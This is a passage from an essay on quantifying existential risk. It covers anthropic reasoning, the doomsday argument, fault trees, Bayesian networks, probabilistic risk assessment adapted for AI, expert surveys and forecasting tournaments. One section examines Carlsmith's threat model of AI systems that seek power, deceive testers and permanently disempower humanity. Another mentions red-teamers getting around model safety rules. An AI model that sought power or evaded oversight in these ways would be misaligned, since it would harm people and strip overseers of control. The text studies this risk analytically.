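Physicists have considered whether empty space could collapse into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it coming or find traces of an earlier one. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) puts an upper limit on the probability of such a collapse without using Earth's survival as evidence.

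Their evidence is that Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose a collapse sterilised any given region once every billion years on average. The region would have a chance of e^(−9.1) of lasting until Earth formed, and e^(−5.1) of lasting until the formation of a planet four billion years older. Other things being equal, observers would be about 55 times more likely to find themselves on the older planet. With one collapse every ten billion years, they would be only 1.5 times more likely. The time intelligent life then takes to evolve reduces both planets' chances by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

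Using a model of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 95% confidence that the average interval between collapses is over 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is over 1.1 billion. They use this to limit the risk that a particle accelerator might set off a collapse. Natural collisions in space produce the relevant conditions at least a thousand times more often than accelerators do, so that risk is at most about one in a trillion a year. The argument does not extend to technologies that do something nature does not, such as engineered microbes.

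### Thomas's case against the shadow

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was no anthropic shadow to avoid. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars. A fatal eruption on Earth would have prevented Jack's existence but not Jill's. They both study Earth's geology and find the same eruptions, none of them fatal. Jill can use this record to estimate how often eruptions happen, because she would have been there to read it whatever it contained. Jack can use it the same way, because the only thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, which is no evidence about volcanoes.

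Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it uses only half of the evidence. Suppose the record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, each of which humans had a 10% chance of surviving. Compare a true eruption rate of 1 in 2 with a rate of 1 in 11, the rate in the record. Humans would be about 79,000 times more likely to survive all 22 periods at the lower rate. If they do survive, a record with exactly two eruptions is about 15 times more likely at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Together, these two ratios favour the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1, the same result a geologist would get by counting eruptions and ignoring the anthropic shadow.

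If Thomas is right, the survival bound needs no correction, and Tegmark and Bostrom could have used the fact that no collapse has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Setting e^(−13.7/t) to 0.05 gives an average interval t of at least 4.5 billion years, which is more reassuring than their 2.5 billion.

Thomas's argument relies on the disputed principle that people should match their expectations to the known chances in ordinary situations, even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Some philosophers would instead start from an imagined state in which you don't know who you are, which can give different answers. I don't see that difficulty in the comparison between Jack and Jill, who have the same geological evidence, so Thomas seems to have the better case. The dispute also matters little for the survival bound, since accepting the shadow would change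 the bound by less than a factor of two unless science takes a nearly fixed time to develop.

### Gott's doomsday argument

In 1993, the astrophysicist Richard Gott used humanity's past survival to estimate how long humanity will last, whatever the hazard. His calculation is one version of the doomsday argument. He assumed that the present is not special, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's total lifespan. There is then a 95% chance that the present falls after the first 2.5% of that lifespan and before the last 2.5%.

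If 2.5% of the lifespan has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past, because 97.5/2.5 = 39. If 97.5% has passed, the future will be 1/39 as long. With a past of 200,000 years, humanity therefore has a 95% chance of lasting between

200,000/39 ≈ 5,100 years and 200,000 × 39 = 7.8 million years more.

The chance that humanity ends within x years is x/(200,000 + x), or about 0.05% for the next century. The rule of succession, a formula for the chance that an unbroken run will end, gives almost the same figure.

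The main objection to Gott's reasoning is that we know too much about the present to treat it as a random moment. Applied to a one-day-old baby, his reasoning gives 95% confidence that the baby will die between 37 minutes and 39 days from now. Nobody would believe this, because people know how long humans live and that a newborn is at the start of life. We also know things about our own time that bear on how long humanity will last, such as that we acquired nuclear weapons only recently.

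The answer also depends on whether one counts years or people. Beard and colleagues describe versions that use a person's place among all the people who will ever be born. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far, and at the present rate about 13 billion more will be born over the next century. The same formula then gives 13/(117 + 13), or a 10% chance that humanity ends within the century, 200 times the figure from counting years.

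Many critics of this version argue that any given person is more likely to exist if more people exist, which would cancel the effect. Fergus Simpson rejects that argument in *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), the source of the estimate of 0.2% a year.

Counting years would have given almost the same answer in 1900 as it does today, and the answer would not change if governments dismantled every nuclear weapon. The doomsday argument can therefore serve at most as a prior, and Beard and colleagues accept it as one. But an assessor who uses it still has to choose between 0.05% and 10%, and this choice usually matters because the evidence is rarely strong enough to outweigh it.

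### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

For human-made hazards, an assessor can count smaller disasters and estimate from them how often a much larger one would happen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, did this for biological attacks. Earlier researchers had found that casualties from terrorism and war follow a power law. In the simple form used here, the chance that an event kills more than x people is

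P(deaths > x) = x^(−a).

Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by 10^a. For attacks with biological or chemical weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie take a to be 0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely.

The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is then 5,000,000,000^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000. If there is one attack a year, and a tenth of attacks this deadly eventually lead to extinction, the annual extinction risk is 1.4 in a million.

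For wars they use an exponent of 0.41, which makes about 1 war in 10,000 that deadly. They assume that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of the worst wars, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. These figures give an extinction risk of 0.5 in a million a year.

The exponent has an enormous effect on the answer. Keeping their other assumptions about attacks and changing only a gives:

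| Exponent a | Chance that an attack kills over 5 billion | Annual extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 76,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 710,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 660,000 | 1 in 6.6 million |
| 1.0 | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |

Another assessor might replace the power law with an exponential distribution, as in a study of influenza pandemics that Beard and colleagues mention. Under an exponential distribution, the probability of an event falls much faster as its size increases. If the average pandemic killed 50 million people, the chance of one killing more than 5 billion would be e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. A power law and an exponential curve can look similar across the small events in a short record and still give very different probabilities for the largest events.

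Records of past biological attacks do little to settle the matter. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, and they killed five people. An attack that killed five billion, a billion times as many, would probably need a disease that spreads from person to person, which anthrax rarely does, so small attacks may be a poor guide to the worst ones.

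Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their extrapolation naive and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They still consider the estimates conservative, because past attacks cannot reflect future technology that might make advanced biological weapons much easier to build.

### Near misses

Gordon Woo (2018), a catastrophe modeller, treats history as only one of the ways events could have gone. He asks how a past event might have turned out worse, which psychologists call a downward counterfactual. In *Counterfactual Volcano Hazard Analysis* (2013), he pointed out that near misses are common even though disasters are rare, and that luck partly determines which crises become disasters.

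Beard and colleagues illustrate the advantage with asteroids of a size that hits Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year. There is a 67% chance that 100 years of records contain no impact, and in that case, counting only impacts would give an estimated risk of zero. Counting near misses gives a better estimate. A circle ten times as wide as Earth has 100 times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about 100 asteroids pass through it for each one that hits. An astronomer would expect to see about 40 passes in a century. Dividing by 100 gives the correct rate of 0.4 impacts a century.

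The calculation works because geometry gives the number of near misses to expect for each impact. Nobody knows the equivalent number for nuclear crises, and Kennedy's odds were one person's impression. It is also unclear whether a nuclear near miss, such as an officer recognising a false alarm in time, means that the world was a single mistake away from war or that the safeguards worked.

Near misses can be useful warnings even without a probability. Woo (2024), in *Downward counterfactual search for cascading losses*, gives the example of two dams near the Libyan city of Derna. In 2022 a Libyan hydrologist pointed out that a 1959 storm would have made the dams fail if they had existed then. In September 2023 heavy rain from Storm Daniel destroyed them, and the flood devastated the city.

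Woo and Johnson, in *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk*, similarly argue that the world would have been better prepared for Covid-19 if people had paid attention in 2015 to how much worse an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, could have been. The Libyan example is more convincing because the hydrologist gave the warning before the disaster, whereas Woo and Johnson chose the MERS example after Covid-19, when they knew which of many imaginable disasters had happened. A hazard that does not exist yet, such as mirror life, has no near misses to study, so assessors have to work out the steps by which it could cause a catastrophe.

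## Chains of steps, fault trees and Bayesian networks

Nobody has shown that an engineered virus ever started a pandemic, so assessors have no past rate to use. But laboratory workers do sometimes catch the germs they study, and infected people do sometimes pass on a disease before anyone isolates them. An assessor can estimate how often each of these happens and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

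P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The vertical bar means "given", so each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. Martin Hellman, for example, estimated the chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Beard and colleagues note that he openly picked his evidence so as not to appear alarmist. His estimate therefore depended on the inputs he chose, even though the multiplication was sound.

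### Two steps and a ten-million-fold disagreement

Lipsitch and Inglesby's dispute with Fouchier over influenza experiments concerns a chain of only two steps. A worker has to catch the virus in the laboratory, and the infection then has to get past the precautions and spread. Lipsitch and Inglesby used American accident records to estimate a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year, and they gave an infection a 5% to 60% chance of spreading around the world. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and about 0.1% a year for each laboratory. Fouchier, who ran such experiments in Rotterdam, estimated less than one such event in 33 billion years.

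Both sides used the same formula, so the whole gap comes from two inputs, how often workers get infected and how often an infection gets out. Fouchier argued that safety standards have generally risen, so past accidents overstate today's danger. This is a fair point and could lower both inputs. But the two inputs together would have to fall by a factor of about 33 million to get from the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range to Fouchier's figure.

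Thirty-three billion years is more than twice the age of the universe. Believing that figure requires being almost certain that the chain includes every way a virus could leave the building. If there were a one-in-a-million chance each year that a worker would hide a fever, go home and start an outbreak, that route alone would be about 33,000 times more likely than Fouchier's total. Very small products usually deserve this suspicion, because including more safeguards in the multiplication can make the result arbitrarily small without reducing the chance that something was overlooked.

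### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain in the study of existential risk is much longer and has almost no accident records to support it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) examines the worry that people will build AI systems that seek power over humans as a means to other goals, and will lose control of them. He splits this worry into six premises, all of which have to come true by 2070.

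| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
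| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for most of these figures. He put premise 3 at 40% because he doubted whether a system with bad objectives could get through testing, since he expected developers to watch for deception. The 40% for premise 5 reflects the difference between $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the defeat of the whole species. He admitted he had not thought much about premise 6.

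In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total. Greater confidence that such systems would arrive by 2070 can't explain the whole increase, because raising the first figure in the table from 65% to 100% would bring the total to only 7.9%. He must also have raised a later figure or allowed more for routes outside the chain.

Readers could not work this out from the overall figures of 5% and then 10% alone. Stating the premises separately also lets them replace a figure they disagree with, as Carlsmith invited them to do, and lets other researchers check the evidence for one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) checked the evidence in this way for a closely related list of claims, which adds the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

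The total is still very unstable. Carlsmith got about 1% when he entered low figures for every premise and about 40% when he entered high ones. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

### Whether long chains mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, has criticised arguments of this kind because an assessor can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. He calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith lists three ways it could happen.

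People may fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. Suppose there is a 40% chance that advanced AI turns out to be hard to control. Each of three bad events has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Considered alone, each event has a 42% chance, and 42% multiplied by itself three times is about 7%. But the events tend to happen together, and the true chance of all three is

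0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.29, or 29%.

Someone who conditions correctly also gets 29%, because the second event has a 79% chance once the first has happened, and the third has an 89% chance once both have happened. The multiplication rule is therefore sound, but using 42% at every step would give the wrong answer. Carlsmith tried to avoid this mistake, writing that his figure for premise 4 was much higher than it would have been if he had not already assumed premises 2 and 3.

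The number of steps can also affect the result, because many people hesitate to call anything about the future nearly certain. An assessor who never gives a step more than 95% will reach an overall probability of at most 74% with six steps and 36% with twenty, even for an event that is bound to happen.

The catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system might seek power without meeting all the conditions in premise 1. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his 5% a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone. He would add a percentage point or two for the scenarios his premises leave out.

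He replies to the rest that using fewer steps has its own dangers. A person who answers the whole question at once may not notice how many separate things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This is weak reassurance because he had spent a long time with the six-premise version and deliberately kept his figures consistent. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

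Other critics worry about the opposite mistake, that a vivid sequence of events can seem more likely than it is. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt. His argument seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the argument with were already worried about AI.

Writing down a probability for each step partly corrects this problem, because the product can't exceed the smallest number in the chain. A reader who finds Carlsmith's story gripping but gives premise 5 only a 5% chance has to accept a total below 5%. Asking what evidence supports each step helps even more. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* and decline to give a probability of extinction. They argue that evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster does not show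 that it could cause extinction, since people live in many places and conditions, and some might adapt. An argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail.

They also reject using a single multiplication of probabilities to cover every kind of AI catastrophe, because misuse by people and loss of control by developers do not involve the same steps. This seems right, and it suggests reading Carlsmith's figure as an estimate for one route. An assessor who wants the total risk from AI needs a way to combine estimates for several routes.

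### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram for doing this. The assessor writes the disaster at the top and works backwards to the things that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough by themselves, while an AND gate joins causes that all have to occur. Here is a small tree with invented numbers for a pandemic that people start within the next ten years:

- a deliberate attack, 2%
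  - a group obtains a suitable virus (10%) AND releases it successfully (20%)
- OR a laboratory accident, 0.5%
  - a worker catches a suitable virus (5%) AND the infection spreads outside (10%)

At an AND gate the assessor multiplies, as in a chain. At an OR gate it is easiest to work out the chance that every route fails and subtract it from 1. If the two routes are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.005) = 0.0249, or about 2.5%.

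Suppose the assessor has forgotten vaccine trials that use live virus, which many scientists suspect of causing the influenza pandemic of 1977. If this route is independent of the others and also has a 2% chance, the total becomes

1 − 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.98 = 0.0444, or about 4.4%.

Including the forgotten branch raises the answer by nearly four-fifths. Nothing in the original calculation would have indicated that the branch was missing, and psychologists have found that people looking at such a tree seldom notice omissions.

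If the assessor forgets a cause under an AND gate, the total is too high rather than too low. For example, a pandemic might also require health officials to miss the first cluster of cases. If they had an even chance of catching it in time, each route would be half as likely as the tree shows. An incomplete tree can therefore mislead in either direction, although a team looking for dangers may be more likely to remember existing safeguards than to identify routes nobody has thought of before.

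A tree also shows which safeguard would reduce the risk most. In the original version, halving the chance that an attacker obtains a virus lowers the total risk by one percentage point, while preventing every laboratory accident lowers it by only half a point. The first safeguard may still reduce the risk more even if all the numbers are somewhat wrong.

### What Bayesian networks add

Ordinary fault trees deal badly with causes that affect several branches at once. In a carelessly run laboratory, workers are more likely to get infected and managers are less likely to isolate them in time. These two events have a common cause, so multiplying their separate probabilities gives the wrong answer.

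In a Bayesian network, the assessor draws each uncertain thing as a node, with arrows from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of its causes. Suppose one laboratory in ten is careless, and that the other figures are these:

| | Careless laboratory | Careful laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker gets infected this year | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that managers would fail to isolate an infected worker in time | 50% | 2% |

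For a laboratory picked at random, the chance of an infection is 2.9% and the chance of a failure to isolate is 6.8%. Multiplying them gives 0.2%. The network keeps the two kinds of laboratory apart:

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.0102, or about 1%.

The right answer is five times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the careless laboratories.

Networks also make it easy to use new evidence. If an inspector learns that a worker has been ill with the virus, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the laboratory is careless from 10% to 69%. The chance that managers would fail to isolate the worker then rises from 6.8% to 35%. Because evidence about one node can change the estimates for others, Beard and colleagues think networks make it easier to learn from near misses. Every fault tree has an equivalent network, so an assessor can start with a tree and convert it later.

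A large Bayesian network requires somebody to supply many probabilities. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report based on a workshop of 22 experts, lists this among the main obstacles to using large networks to model AI risk, along with the computing involved and the difficulty of getting reliable figures from experts. The result also depends on the starting probabilities. In the example, doubling the share of careless laboratories from 10% to 20% nearly doubles the risk.

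### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers have combined these tools for decades under the name probabilistic risk assessment. The method became prominent in the American space programme during Apollo. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex machine. The study also used event trees, which work in the opposite direction, starting with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and following what happens as each safety system works or fails.

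Nuclear engineers know what a reactor is made of and have records of how often pumps and valves break. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why people assessing AI lack equivalent knowledge. Nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, because its developers trained it instead of assembling it from components they understood. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing such a system to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

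Their adaptation keeps the chains but uses ranges instead of precise numbers. For each scenario, the assessors multiply the chance that an AI system has some dangerous capability, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that harm follows. They then place the result in one of nine bands, most of which cover a factor of ten. The highest band runs from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. They rate the severity of the harm on a separate six-level scale. They must also record their evidence and assumptions for every estimate.

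The evidence can come from tests of the system. Suppose one step in a scenario requires a user to get around the system's safety rules, and hired testers have succeeded in 30% of their attempts. The assessors would consider how closely the test resembled real use, then treat the 30% as partial evidence of how likely that step is. A low success rate is harder to interpret, since the testers may not have found the best method.

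When several scenarios concern the same part of a system, Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level among them rather than an average, which could hide the worst case. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it does not give the total risk. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 1%, but the summary would still show 1 in 1,000.

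SaferAI, a French research organisation, has gone further towards exact figures. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the harm attackers would do without AI, then how much AI adds. For a given kind of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage a successful attempt does.

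In a hypothetical case, 50 criminal groups each try a cyberattack ten times a year. The attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. If each success costs $2 million, the expected loss is $50 million a year. An AI system that raises the hardest step's success rate from 25% to 50% doubles the loss to $100 million. If it also makes the attack easy enough for another 50 groups to try equally often, the loss doubles again to $200 million.

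A test of the AI system would show at most the change in the hardest step. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* when they say that capability scores are inputs to a risk estimate and not the estimate itself. The figures AI companies have published have mostly been capability scores.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each quantity, instead of one number. A computer then picks a value from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. This produces a spread of possible losses, which the assessor can use to estimate, say, the chance that damage will exceed $1 billion in a year.

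SaferAI has tried the method on cyberattacks, using a Bayesian network to model the risk without AI. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the baseline figures came from intelligence on real attackers, past cases and expert judgement, and one specialist reviewed each model. The estimates of how much AI adds to the risk have less support. Cybersecurity experts made them for one scenario in a structured study, and the researchers experimented with using language models in place of experts to produce estimates in bulk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check any of these figures against.

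Cyberattacks are also a favourable case because they happen often and their financial losses are recorded. In a chain that ends in existential catastrophe, test results and incident reports mostly inform the early steps, so the figures for later steps remain judgements, however carefully the assessors measure the early ones.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each deals with its worst accidents by combining probability estimates with fixed requirements that a design must meet regardless of the estimates. American aviation regulations, for instance, require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but manufacturers must also satisfy specific design rules. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI. They concede that nobody can yet provide strong ones,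 because nobody understands well enough how AI systems work internally, and they call for research into systems that developers could prove safe.

### Failure modes nobody has listed

Engineers who use probabilistic risk assessment assume they can identify most of the ways a machine might fail before it does. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is a poor fit for advanced AI, which people use for almost anything in almost any setting. The recent frameworks deal with the problem mainly by searching more widely for hazards.

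Wisakanto and colleagues sort the sources and targets of harm under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and what parts of the world it can affect. For each entry, assessors imagine the highest level it could plausibly reach while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harm both from a system that makes mistakes and from one that does something too well. They can then look at pairs of entries, since a system may be tolerable with either expert knowledge of computer security or access to a power company's network, but not with both.

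They also trace chains in both directions. An assessor who starts from an ability to write software might arrive at an attack on a power grid. The same assessor, working backwards from a long national blackout, might think of a cause that isn't an attack, such as an AI system that gives engineers bad advice during a storm.

Murray and colleagues use a similar grid of attackers, targets and methods, but they model only the combinations that seem most relevant, since nobody could model them all. If an assessor models 20 out of 200 scenarios and adds up the results, the total leaves out the other 180, so it needs a separate allowance for them unless the 20 are meant to represent the full set.

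Searches of this kind find some hazards that would otherwise be unforeseen, and they probably do it better than a team that just writes down what comes to mind. But Wisakanto and colleagues say their method cannot completely address unknown unknowns. They recommend repeating the assessment as systems change and leaving an "ample buffer" in the estimated risk. A buffer could mean doubling the estimate or multiplying it by a hundred, and that choice may affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. They also keep the highest estimate when assessors disagree, which adds some margin, but only for scenarios that somebody has written down.

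## Expert surveys, Delphi panels and forecasting tournaments

Where there are too few records to estimate from, the probabilities in a chain or a fault tree are people's opinions. Researchers can ask one person or average the answers of many. They can also let experts read each other's reasons and answer again, give more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers, or pay people for accuracy. These procedures remove some mistakes, but none makes it possible to check a forecast of extinction.

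### Single figures and surveys

Several public statements about AI in September 2026 put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said that nobody knows how to estimate this chance. But he has given estimates himself, including 10% to 20% within thirty years, in a BBC interview in December 2024.

A probability given without a specific outcome and time period shows only roughly how worried the speaker is, and even that can be hard to judge. Karger, an economist who studies forecasting, gives an example in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

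Averaging many people's answers cancels out some individual quirks. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it recruited 2,778 people who had published in major conferences and journals. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

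Wording had a much larger effect elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance on every occupation being fully automatable by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one based on the question they were asked.

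Critics object that AI Impacts' survey treats AI researchers as having special insight into whether AI will wipe out humanity, when building AI systems gives them none. In the group's *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that people underestimate how robust it is, perhaps partly because her group described the 2022 methods too briefly. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in 2026, when the answers were already old for such a fast-changing field.

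Survey results also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The mean was higher, at 34%, because very high answers raise a mean more than a median. People who think the risk is negligible seldom work in the field or attend such meetings, so a survey there can't establish what informed people in general believe.

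### Delphi panels

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the other answers and the reasons for them, and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds in total. Anonymity serves the same purpose as private scoring in a horizon scan, and reading the reasons lets experts correct mistakes they made by overlooking a fact. The answers may converge because the group has found the truth or because people with unusual views have given way.

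Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study had three rounds in late 2025, according to Noetel (2026), one of its leaders. The experts rated 24 categories of AI risk, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and the centralisation of power (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). They estimated how likely and how severe the harm would be, who was most vulnerable to it and who was most responsible for preventing it. According to MIT Sloan, they did this for 2025 to 2030 under two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and one in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

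The experts judged that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 categories each have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These probabilities are far higher than most estimates of existential risk, but they refer to much smaller harms. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Hurricane Katrina would meet the financial threshold. A million deaths would be about 1 in 8,000 people alive today, far below the 10% that some authors require even for a global catastrophe. Someone could therefore accept all 18 judgements and still think that AI has almost no chance of ending humanity.

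The study is more useful for deciding who should act. The experts thought users of AI and other affected people were the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose systems and those who govern AI were the most responsible for reducing the risks. A ranking like this can still be right when the probabilities are far off, as long as the errors affect all the categories similarly.

### Cooke's method

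A Delphi panel usually counts every expert equally, including those who are badly overconfident. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to detect them. Alongside the questions of interest, the analyst asks "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each one, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle value and a 5% chance of being above the high value.

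Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore find about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers in those four intervals. To measure the departure from this pattern, the analyst calculates

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in interval i and sᵢ is the share that did. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, which statisticians approximate by comparing 2 × 20 × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Three invented experts might score as follows:

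| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 |
| Somewhat overconfident | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 |
| Very overconfident | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.0000014 |

The analyst then multiplies this calibration score by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. The product is the expert's weight, except that anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets zero weight. If the three experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would have ten times the influence of the second, and the third would have almost none.

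Volcanologists have used Cooke's method during eruptions, and climate scientists have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Both groups can write seed questions that resemble the questions they want answered. An assessor of existential risk can ask AI experts how AI systems will score on tests next year, but skill at predicting those scores may have little to do with skill at predicting extinction. A large forecasting tournament has produced some evidence on whether the two skills are related.

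### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a forecasting tournament, organisers score participants on accuracy and reward those who do well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used earlier tournaments to identify "superforecasters", people with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions such as who will win a foreign election. From June to October 2022, he, Karger and their colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts debated threats to humanity.

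There were 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. Some 500 people had applied, and analysts identified the experts by their publications and work history. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that there were 59 questions and that participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. Everyone had to forecast the main existential risks and a selection of shorter-term questions, such as spending on AI.

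Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

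FRI set aside money to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030. It couldn't do the same for 2100, so it used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts will say. The idea is that trying to guess a careful group's judgement makes people think carefully about the question. Karger describes a test in which 1,500 members of the public answered short-term questions. Those paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as those paid for being right, and both did better than people with no incentive. But reciprocal scoring also rewards anyone who correctly predicts a shared mistake. The report on the tournament mainly uses participants' own beliefs, which were not rewarded.

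FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table combines medians from Karger with those in a summary by FRI and Hadshar. The expert figures for AI come from about 30 AI specialists, and those for nuclear war from about ten nuclear specialists.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
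| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |

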